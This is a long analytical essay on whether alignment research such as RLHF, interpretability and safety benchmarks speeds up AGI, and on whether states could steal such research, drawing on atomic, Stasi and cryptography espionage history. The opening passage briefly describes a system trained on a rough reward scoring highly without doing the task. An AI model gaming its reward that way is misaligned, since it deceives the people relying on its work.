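The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It began with a problem in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. A programmer has to define the reward, which is hard for a task like cleaning a table. Nobody can write an exact formula for a well-cleaned table, and a system trained on a rough one may score highly without cleaning much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) linked this difficulty to the worry that AI systems would pursue different goals from their makers'.

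Their solution was to let people judge. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. From many such choices a second network, the reward model, learned to predict what people would prefer. It used the rule

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards it assigns to the clips. If R₁ is larger by one, the predicted chance is 73%. The system then practised against the reward model, which never gets tired, and people had to judge less than 1% of its behaviour. After about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot could do a backflip.

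Christiano and colleagues were motivated by safety, but they also wrote that the approach could extend the reach of machine learning. They acknowledged that other researchers had been training systems on human feedback since at least 2009, and described their own contribution as making it work with modern deep learning. So somebody else might well have developed the method, though perhaps later.

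By 2019, researchers at OpenAI had applied the method to language models. Three years later its alignment team used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
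2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings, using about 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model practised on about 31,000 more prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers.

The contractors preferred the result to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion, though this doesn't mean the small model knew more. The training made models worse on some standard language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax" and could mostly avoid by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. RLHF mainly got the model to use abilities it already had in the way a customer wanted, which is still worth a lot to anyone selling a model.

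OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with RLHF, in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Rival companies adopted the method. Anthropic, for example, had a model make some of the comparisons according to written principles, which made the feedback cheaper.

It is harder to say how much this sped up AGI. Paul Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT took off because it was a conversational assistant that many more people could easily try, when few realised how good language models had become. One commenter disagreed, and thought ChatGPT's success had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment. The two then compared OpenAI's last model before RLHF with its first one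 after, and Christiano thought the difference was modest. Another participant pointed out that OpenAI might have changed the training data at the same time, which would make the comparison weak evidence of RLHF's effect.

Christiano's and the commenter's views were closer than they sounded. The commenter put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it, and Christiano accepted that figure. He guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later, and that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He had a personal stake in a low number, and the commenter thought the $10 billion would do three to five times as much to hasten AGI as the same amount of ordinary AI investment. But even if Christiano's figures were several times too low, the difference would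 be months.

The kind of research that had this effect matters more to the theorist's question than the size of the effect. A thief could have written the central idea of RLHF on one page, and any developer with a language model would have wanted it. But RLHF came with working experiments from the start, unlike the theorist's notes.

### What engineers learned from looking inside models

Interpretability research studies how trained models work internally. Its best-documented contribution to capabilities concerns an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most language models. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to compare every word with every other, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. State space models keep a running summary instead, so the work only roughly doubles, but they used to be bad at language.

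In 2022, researchers at Anthropic argued that much of transformers' ability to learn from a prompt comes from "induction heads", parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) based a test on this idea. A model reads a string of symbols containing a special marker, and when the marker appears again, the model has to recall what came after it the first time. Small models with attention scored 100%, while two existing kinds of state space model scored 36% and 7%.

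Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models couldn't remember and compare individual words well enough, and designed a new layer, H3, that could. It scored 100%. It also predicted real text much better than the older designs, with a perplexity of 21.0 against their 24.0 and 24.9 (lower is better). A transformer scored 20.6.

Interpretability did inspire a new architecture, as its engineers said, but the same experiments suggest that its importance was limited. When the team put two attention layers back into H3, its perplexity fell to 19.6, better than the transformer's. The same change brought one of the older designs to 19.8, so once a model had a little attention, the insight from interpretability lowered perplexity by only 0.2.

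A year later, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) combined H3's structure with a way to select what the model keeps in memory based on its input. Gu and Dao said they drew on intuition from induction heads and from a second artificial task unrelated to interpretability. They also noted a link to the gates in recurrent networks, a much older idea. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size.

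In 2023, a participant in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3, observed that no advance inspired by interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. That may no longer be true. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models with many layers of Mamba's successor and only a few of attention. The largest, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters and generates text five times as fast as other leading open models with similar accuracy. Some of that speed comes from other design choices. The benefit is also more efficient operation more than any new ability, though a government short of chips would value that efficiency.

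The people who used the induction-head result were already trying to build a better state space model and knew roughly what it lacked. They resemble the pioneers Byrnes worried about, who search obscure literature for the one component they need. Interpretability research gave them a hint about which ability was missing. Anthropic had published the result, so they didn't need permission or secret information to use it.

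Some participants in the same discussion thought interpretability helps capabilities more than it helps alignment, because alignment is harder and fewer people work on it. Someone replied that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more adds little, while a single workable approach to a hard problem could help a lot. H3 fits this reply fairly well, since it improved one design when good alternatives already existed.

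### Tests that became yardsticks

Evaluations give developers a target, though they don't improve a model on their own. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine, was created to study scalable oversight, meaning how people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Developers now routinely use it to show how capable their models are. Nobody has documented how much GPQA sped up progress, and without it developers would presumably have used another hard exam.

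GPQA was one of the tests in the best-known study of whether safety benchmarks measure safety at all. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to know how often developers could present a more capable model as a safer one. They put the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests into a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and adjusted the columns to a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighting of the tests, PC₁, along which the models differed most. Each model's capabilities score is its row multiplied by that weighting:

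capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. Finally, they calculated how closely the models' ranking by this number agreed with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean the same order, and −100% the reverse order. They counted anything under 40% as low. For comparison, capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

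| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, meant for oversight experiments | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
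| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely track capabilities. The correlations they found can't show that half of safety research helps build AGI. More capable models get more TruthfulQA questions right, but training a model to avoid misconceptions doesn't necessarily make it more capable at anything else. The correlations also come from models of very different sizes, from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, and developers may have given the bigger ones more safety training.

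The study matters for theft in a narrower way, because a safety team that judges its methods by a score that rises with capability will tend to find methods that raise capability, and a thief would want those. Ren and colleagues thought this had already happened to scalable oversight, a name researchers increasingly used for step-by-step feedback that made models better at mathematics.

Later studies suggest that "safety" covers several distinct properties. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models take dangerous actions and found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between safety and capability. It measured capability using LMArena, a public leaderboard that Ren's team had counted as a test of alignment. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests for AI agents. In an exploratory analysis of 18 models, scores on two of the tests rose with capability, while scores on AgentHarm,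 which checks whether an agent refuses harmful tasks, fell. The median correlation between the tests was only 0.22.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied statistical methods from educational testing to 134 models and found that eight safety benchmarks measured three distinct abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability usually ranked models in a similar order, but tests of the same safety concept often did not. This might mean only that concepts such as honesty have several parts. Either way, no single figure could express how much safety research would help a thief, who would benefit from an improved version of RLHF but gain little from a better test for stereotypes.

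### What a theory of agents could add

None of these benchmarks covers the theorist's kind of work. Nobody has publicly shown that a theory of agents or abstraction made a leading AI system more capable. MIRI nervously checked its logical induction result before publishing it in 2016, and no well-known AI system uses it.

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* scores safety papers by how much they depended on advances in AI capabilities. Papers on evaluations had a median score of 3 and papers on theory a median of 1, and none of the theory papers needed a frontier model. The low theory scores are weaker evidence of harmlessness than they seem, because a theory that depends little on AI progress could still contribute to it. Theorists seldom try their ideas on models, so such a contribution could go unnoticed.

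Some people close to safety research expect it to help someone build AGI. Conjecture, a London company founded to work on alignment, was sure that some of its staff would find ways to make AI more capable. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) listed what they should not leak, including any specific theory that leads to faster training. The list even covered Conjecture's interest in a technique others had already published, since that interest alone might draw attention to the technique. These precautions only show what Conjecture feared, and the policy gave no example of such a theory.

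The best argument that safety research would help someone build AGI is that a theory precise enough to predict what a system will do with its goals would also show an engineer how the system learns and plans. If Wentworth worked out which abstractions every good learner eventually arrives at, someone might build a system that looked for them directly and needed far less data. Many alignment researchers reply that they study how easily people can direct a system, whatever its abilities. That distinction works for a finished method such as a lie detector, but it is much harder to maintain for a theory that has to explain how the system thinks before it can explain how to direct it.

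The history of existing systems is evidence against this. Researchers at Google invented the transformer for language tasks, and Alec Radford at OpenAI began training it to predict large amounts of text. Neither project was alignment research. After that, most of the improvement came from more computing power, more data and a lot of trial and error. Among the models without chat training in Ren's study, the rankings by training compute and by capability had a correlation of 96.5%. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called it the "bitter lesson" that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in researchers' own understanding. A participant in the H3 discussion could name only a few lasting additions to neural networks, such as attention and skip connections (which let information bypass a layer), and none of them came from a theory of agents.

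The history is good evidence that AI builders have not needed a theory of agents so far. It doesn't show how much a correct and complete theory would help them, because they have never had one. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out, in 1824, what limits their efficiency, and Rudolf Diesel later designed a better engine with Carnot's theory in mind. Most theories are less useful than Carnot's. A private theory of agents probably has a small chance of mattering a great deal, and its author probably can't tell in advance whether it will.

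### Why being ignored on average is weak comfort

Spies are probably more likely to notice a theory if it matters, so multiplying the chance that a theory matters by the overall chance that spies notice it can greatly underestimate the chance of both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of 10,000 private theories would really help someone build AGI, and that spies notice 40% of those and 1% of the rest. They would notice 295 theories, 200 of which would help. If they were equally likely to notice any theory, only about 15 of those 295 would help.

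| | Spies notice | Spies don't notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory matters | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Theory doesn't matter | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 295 | 9,705 | 10,000 |

Spies notice only 295 theories, or about 3%. If whether a theory matters had no bearing on whether spies notice it, about 0.15% of theories (5% times 3%), or 15, would both matter and attract spies. The true number is 200, or 2%, almost fourteen times as many.

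If a theorist's work is one of the 500 theories that could do harm if a spy read them, the chance that spies notice it is 40%. Spies ignore 97% of theories overall, but that average consists almost entirely of harmless ones, so it offers this theorist little reassurance.

Spies might be more likely to notice a theory if it is important, because its author tends to get results, hire people, talk to AI companies and perhaps build something that works. H3's designers used the induction-head finding in the year Anthropic published it. Wentworth's two conditions for extreme secrecy, an attentive adversary and a large immediate gain, are therefore more likely to occur together than if they were independent.

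The link between a theory's importance and the chance that spies notice it may be weaker than that. If spies can't tell a good theory from a bad one and notice 3% of each, simply multiplying the two probabilities is right. If researchers hide important theories so well that spies notice only 0.5% of them, the chance that a theory is both important and noticed falls to 0.025%. Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth, but RLHF and induction heads suggest that capable readers quickly recognise a useful idea once it comes with an experiment, though they might not recognise a theory without one.

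The theorist would also learn little from years without any sign of interest, even if he or she could be certain that no spy had noticed the theory. In the example, 300 of the 9,705 unnoticed theories are important, so going unnoticed lowers the chance that a theory is important only from 5% to about 3%.

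## Whether a state could build AGI from stolen theory

The engineers who designed H3 knew from interpretability research what they wanted, and still had to train many models to find out whether their design worked. A government that stole the theorist's notes would have much more work to do, even if it employed somebody who understood them, because nobody has yet turned the notes into a design. A design is also only a small part of building a frontier AI system.

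### What the notes leave out

The government would also need chips, electricity, training data, engineers, and the know-how that engineers pick up on the job and seldom write down. It would have to pay for many failed experiments. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) collects recent figures for several of these costs. Some of the figures come from a consultancy and are best read as rough guides.

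| What a builder needs | Scale in 2026 | How stolen theory might help |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 AI processors, including supporting equipment | The builder needs fewer, if the theory makes training more efficient |
| Electricity | 130 to 180 megawatts for that cluster, and years of waiting for power and cooling equipment | As for chips |
| Data | Material good enough for training is scarce | The system learns from less, if the theory shows how |
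| Training | Hundreds of millions of dollars for one frontier model | Fewer false starts, if the theory is right |
| Research staff | A quarter to a half of development costs | Hardly at all |
| Tacit knowledge | Money alone doesn't buy it | Hardly at all |

The cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Stealing the notes would be cheap by comparison. Even at the lower estimate, the money spent on the cluster would pay for 300 of the $10 million operations that RAND considers standard for a leading state.

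But matching an older model gets cheaper every year. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a developer in 2026 could spend less than $10 million to match a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. A government can also skip the training and download a model such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Any government can therefore start fairly close to the frontier, so a stolen theory is useful only if it gets the government further than the free models do.

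How much time the theory would save depends on what is delaying the government. Suppose it needs three years to work out a theory and five to build data centres, and does both at once. It will be ready in five years whether or not it steals the theory. But if the theory halves the number of chips it needs, and it can build the smaller data centres in three years, the theft saves two years. So a country that is short of chips would gain the most from a theory that makes training more efficient, and little from one that only explains why current methods work.

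Tacit knowledge is harder to steal than documents. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of research taste, the ability to tell which problems are worth working on. It quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says doctoral students acquire taste partly by pitching ideas to an adviser and watching the adviser's face. A spy could help a scientist defect, but Moscow found it hard to trust even its own atomic spies after they left the United States, so it got limited use out of them. A government could also just hire the theorist, which would give it both the notes and the one person who fully understands them.

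Nobody yet knows how to make the theorist's ideas work in a large system, so a thief's engineers would have to work that out themselves. By contrast, a thief who took OpenAI's training methods would be missing know-how that people at OpenAI already have.

### Who would do the building

An intelligence service is unlikely to build AGI itself. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion, more than a third of what the United States spent on all its intelligence agencies in 2024. There is no public evidence that any spy agency trains frontier models.

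The agency would do better to pass the notes to a company or national laboratory that already has the chips and engineers. China and the United States together control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and all fifty top-ranked models come from them. According to MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), China's armed forces already devote most of their technical attention and resources to technology from elsewhere, which they buy, reverse-engineer or steal. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which blends defence and commercial interests, gives officials a ready channel to private companies.

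The company might not want the notes. Its engineers would have to trust documents whose origin the agency would probably not explain, and each additional reader could expose the theft. The company would also have to divert chips from a model it expects to work to test a theory that may fail. Wentworth's point about the theory-practice gap applies to these engineers too, unless a senior official orders them to try the theory.

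American agencies already get their AI from companies. In 2024 Microsoft gave US intelligence agencies a version of GPT-4 that ran without an internet connection, and in 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government has since taken more control. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Commerce Department required Anthropic in June 2026 to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. An executive order that month set up a standing process for the government to review frontier models before their release.

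Access to a model helps people understand stolen work, though it does not give them the ability to train a model. An American intelligence officer who could not follow forty pages on self-referential reasoning could ask a frontier model to explain them. Chinese operatives could probably do the same with a Chinese model, or with an American one through an ordinary commercial account, which is how the hackers who used Claude Code got access.

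Other governments would find it much harder to build AGI from a stolen theory. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country besides the United States and China is on a credible path to building its own frontier AI. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it still depends on American chips and is subject to American export conditions. Saudi Arabia, whose officials allegedly had contact with the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, plans to put more than $100 billion into its national AI company under similar American oversight. Countries like these might find a stolen theory more useful to trade with a larger power than to develop themselves.

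### How much the atomic spies saved

The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb is the best-known case of a government building something from stolen science. During the Second World War, spies in the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first bombs, sent Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists copied it and tested their version on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test.

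*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains that the second copy of the design was useful because it made an American trick less likely. The leaders of the Soviet project had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. The design also helped them get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, most of which the Western allies had bought up. The poor ore left to the Soviets was better suited to making plutonium than to separating the uranium for a simpler kind of bomb. A stolen method that let a country build AI with fewer or worse chips could similarly weaken export controls.

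Historians and officials disagree about how much time the spies saved. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated at least 18 months. The committee noted that the Americans had built three plants to separate uranium, each using a different process, before they found that one process was far better. Fuchs had worked on that process, so the Soviets could skip the other two. The committee reasoned that the American project would have been at least 18 months further along if it had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945. This assumes the Soviets could use the information as well as the Americans would have.

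The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cited estimates that espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme about two years. The historian David Holloway (1994) thought the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. That implies a saving of two to three years, though this is an expert's judgment and nobody can measure the actual figure.

Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies saved any time. The Soviets did not trust the stolen material, and laboriously checked and adapted it. Gordin still thinks the material "surely saved much uncertainty". Alex Wellerstein, who studies nuclear secrecy, wrote in a comment under his essay *Why spy?* (2015) that the time saved is hard to estimate because the Soviets redid all of the work independently. Most of the work of building a bomb is producing the uranium or plutonium. The spies sent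 some information about this, but the Soviets had to figure out most of it themselves.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* agrees with Holloway, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. According to the historian Vince Houghton, American scientists and officials had agreed that the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. The Soviet test surprised them by coming almost four years earlier, but that does not settle the question, because they may have underestimated Soviet scientists.

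Two or three years can matter a great deal. In 1948, Stalin turned down North Korea's request to support an invasion of the South. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from intervening. If AGI is as important as the people who worry about its theft believe, getting it two or three years sooner could matter more.

But the Soviets had advantages that a thief of alignment theory would not have. They were copying something that had worked, as everybody knew after Hiroshima, and they had plant designs and physical samples. Holloway also thinks they could use the intelligence only because their own physicists were already advanced. The theorist's notes describe something that nobody has built. The countries with the strongest AI researchers could make the best use of the notes, but those researchers are also the most likely to find the same ideas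 without help.

How far the atomic case applies to AI also depends on how AGI is developed. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that if scaling up today's methods would produce it, stealing abstract ideas won't help much, and a thief should look for engineering details. If AGI requires a breakthrough that fits on a few pages, stealing those pages could matter as much as stealing the bomb design.

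### What East Germany got from its spies

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measured what East Germany's whole economy gained from espionage, whereas most studies follow a single secret. It used a database in which the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, recorded what its foreign informants sent home, with dates, code names and keywords.

Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match reports from 1970 to 1989 with industries. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), a summary of the study, says they analysed 151,627 reports across 16 sectors. They wanted to know whether East German industries that received more stolen information afterwards gained on their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, or how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. Their method took this general form:

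change in productivity gap = β × (past stolen information) + controls

The controls included each side's own research and how far behind the East had started. A negative β means industries closed the gap faster when their spies sent more information.

The Stasi might have spied most on industries that were about to improve anyway, which would make spying look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in a working paper with the same title, tried to rule this out by counting only information from informants who had been in place since the start of the period. They also looked at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both tests gave slightly larger effects than the original method. If Stasi reports had merely tracked changes in West German industry, they might also have predicted how West Germany was doing against other Western countries, but they did not.

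In the published study, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that East German productivity, as a share of West German productivity, would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. By that estimate, spying raised that ratio by about 15% (1 / (1 − 0.133) ≈ 1.15). The American Economic Association's summary puts the returns at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

Relatively few high-quality reports produced most of the benefit, which gives the theorist some reason to worry, because one document among thousands can matter. The industries whose technology was closest to West Germany's gained the most, which fits Holloway's view that the Soviets could use stolen physics because they were already good at physics. The Stasi had a department that evaluated incoming material, and according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017), administrators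 then routed the information across the economy. A modern agency could set up something similar for AI research.

According to the 2017 paper, the spying also tended to crowd out East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whom the paper cites, considers the whole effort a failure for that reason, but Glitz and Meyersson think it succeeded overall. They estimate that without the spying, the productivity gap in electronics would have reached 562% in 1989 instead of 416%. Even so, East German electronics was still far behind after two decades of prolific theft.

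Nearly everything the Stasi took was about products that Western companies could already make, such as microprocessors and polyester fibre. The study is therefore better evidence about stealing a company's training methods than about stealing a theory. A state that obtains an efficient way to train language models can use it to train its next model, much as an East German factory could use a recipe for polyester.

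### Why modern weapons are hard to copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, think stolen designs help much less than they used to. In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), they compare Germany's imitation of British battleships before the First World War with China's attempts to match American stealth fighters. Germany succeeded quickly, while China struggled despite foreign investment, access to global suppliers and extensive spying. The Gillis argue that weapons have become enormously more complex, and that this has outweighed the ways globalisation and the internet make copying easier.

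*Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019) explains why stolen plans are hard to use. They may be out of date, omit details or contain instructions that make no sense to outsiders. A fighter jet has hundreds of thousands of parts, and a slight impurity in a turbine blade or a bolt tightened slightly wrong can destroy the aircraft. The necessary knowledge is spread over thousands of people, so kidnapping one brilliant engineer would not help much.

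Mauro Gilli argued that determination doesn't shorten the time it takes to learn to build a technology. He was answering political scientists, who often said that a government that wanted the technology badly enough would get it. China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

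The political scientist Robert Farley raised other objections in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). Governments restrict the export of weapons technology because they think others could copy it, and these laws may explain part of China's difficulty. He also thought the Gillis had said too little about the arms trade, through which countries acquire advanced technology legally. And battleships may just have been easy to copy. In a two-part reply, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis agreed that some inventions are easier to copy than others, but argued that over 150 years the rise in complexity mattered far more. The second part added that China was behind in engines and aerospace software as well as stealth.

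By 2021 China was displaying its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese engines in place of Russian ones. Copying took a long time, as the Gillis said it would, but did not fail.

AI is probably easier to copy than a fighter. Copied code is identical to the original, and engineers can try again quickly after a failed training run, which wastes money and some weeks but doesn't kill a pilot. AI hardware is closer to the Gillis' examples. China has found advanced chips very hard to make, and stolen theory would not help it make them. A theory also gives an imitator less to copy than a blueprint does, so the thief would be doing original research, with a head start of uncertain length.

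### What secret mathematicians have done

In 2022 Wentworth doubted that any spy agency had a world-class machine-learning laboratory. No public evidence has proved him wrong about their ability to build models, but two agencies have a strong record of understanding difficult theory.

In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ in Britain, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, but he had no practical way to do it. Three years later Clifford Cocks, a new recruit who had studied number theory, heard about the problem and worked out a method in an evening. Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, found another in 1974. The American academics Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a version of Cocks's method the following year. GCHQ did not reveal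 its work until 1997.

The NSA kept another discovery secret for even longer. In 1974 an IBM team designing a cipher discovered differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by studying how small changes to a message change the encrypted text. The NSA apparently knew the technique already, and IBM agreed to keep it quiet. Eli Biham and Shamir published it in 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed that his team had known about it and strengthened the cipher against it.

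Ellis's idea was roughly as developed as the theorist's notes. It was plausible but incomplete, and it needed an insight that Ellis didn't have. GCHQ recognised that the idea was important, kept it for three years and then found somebody who could finish it, which is good evidence that secret organisations can develop theory. But GCHQ made little use of the result, partly because computers were too slow in the 1970s, while the academics' version later protected much of the world's online commerce.

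Cryptography was also the agencies' own field. They had employed mathematicians to work on codes for decades, and those mathematicians could recognize valuable ideas. No agency seems to specialize in AI in the same way. The best AI researchers mostly work for companies, which can pay them far more than a government does and give them better computers. Wentworth's doubt is therefore a fairly good reason to think that an agency would not build AGI from the notes on its own, but it is weak evidence that nobody there could understand them.

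### Whether AI can do the missing work

In all of these historical cases, people had to do the engineering. AI agents can now do some of it under human supervision, so a laboratory with a strong model can probably test ideas that it would once have lacked the staff for.

AI models could narrow the gap between theory and practice, which is Wentworth's main reason for expecting engineers to ignore theory. If a model can write the code and run a small experiment overnight, an engineer can try dozens of unlikely ideas. Models have also become very good at mathematics, so they might repair the theorist's half-finished proofs or show that they can't be repaired.

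Models may be worse at research that requires judgment, such as coming up with new ideas or recognizing which results matter. They can also be unreliable, so a team that used a model to test a theory would have to check its output, as the hackers who used Claude Code had to.

If AI models are good at carrying out ideas but poor at having new ones, stolen theory might supply what a government with capable AI agents is short of. Such a government could gain more from a page of original thinking than it would have a few years ago. But a theory as rough as the theorist's would probably need many attempts, each informed by the last, and a model with poor judgment might give up on a good idea too early.

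Computing power would still limit what the thief could do. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in AI training efficiency from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. When they tested important improvements on small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they eventually explained came from the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, whose advantage grows with computing power.

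Some stolen ideas might therefore look useless in a cheap test. Suppose that a method's advantage over existing ones is

gain = (C / C₀)^k

where C is the computing power of a training run and C₀ is that of a small experiment. If k is 0.2, the small experiment shows no gain at all, while a run with 100,000 times as much computing power is ten times as efficient. A careful team could notice the trend earlier, because the gain would be about 1.6 with ten times the computing power and 2.5 with a hundred times. It would have to take the theory seriously enough to run the larger experiments.

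Other improvements need very little computing power to develop. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers limited to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many university departments could afford, could have developed about half of them. A government could therefore easily screen stolen ideas, even if it needed an industrial partner to turn the best ones into a frontier system.

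A government that can't use the stolen notes today can keep them and, for almost no money, try each new AI model on them until one can develop the theory. But other laboratories will have those models too, and another laboratory may find the same idea first.

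## Whether secrecy protects research from spies

Secrecy has to prevent theft, because nobody can take back notes that a government has already copied. People who call for secrecy may want to stop an idea from spreading to AI companies and other researchers, or to stop a state from taking it.

Not publishing an idea does a lot to stop it from spreading, because most people who could use the theorist's notes would never break into an account to read them. One participant in an online debate about secrecy pointed out that many excellent researchers don't work for governments, and that an idea can't speed up their work if they never see it.

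A state can steal research that hasn't been published. The theorist's notes sit in the same cloud account whether or not they become a paper, and only better security would make them harder to take. Without it, leaving them unpublished hides them from possible collaborators but not from a spy agency. Aschenbrenner thought the leading AI companies were in much the same position in 2024. He wrote in *Situational Awareness* that they had stopped publishing their advances but stored information on services that were easy to hack, and joked that they were sharing their methods with Chinese researchers but not American ones.

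Withholding research mostly just delays even ordinary rivals. Another participant in the debate, who had spent much of a career around people trying to keep secrets, said that once more than two or three people know something interesting, secrecy can only slow its spread. An idea may go unnoticed for years, then spread quickly once it reaches someone who sees an implication that others missed.

### How physicists stopped publishing on fission

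Physicists made the best-known attempt to keep their own research from a hostile government. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed it from their letters and interviews. In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough neutrons to split other atoms, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Leo Szilard asked him to keep work on fission secret.

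By March, Szilard and his friends had persuaded Fermi to delay some papers, and they proposed a wider scheme. Journals would accept papers as usual, to record who had made each discovery first, but would not print them until it was clear they would do no harm. Manuscripts would go only to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed to help.

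Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to withhold its findings. They feared losing credit and funding to rivals who did publish, and they thought the American press had already revealed the main result. They also doubted that anyone could keep papers circulating in four countries away from Germany and the Soviet Union. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. German physicists wrote to their government. According to Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, some of them met a week later to set up the Uranium Club, which coordinated German research on fission.

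The physicists tried again in 1940, after the war had changed many minds. The American government let them decide what to censor. In June two researchers at Berkeley published a paper describing a step towards making plutonium, without realizing that it was relevant to bombs, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists could publish on fission, a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

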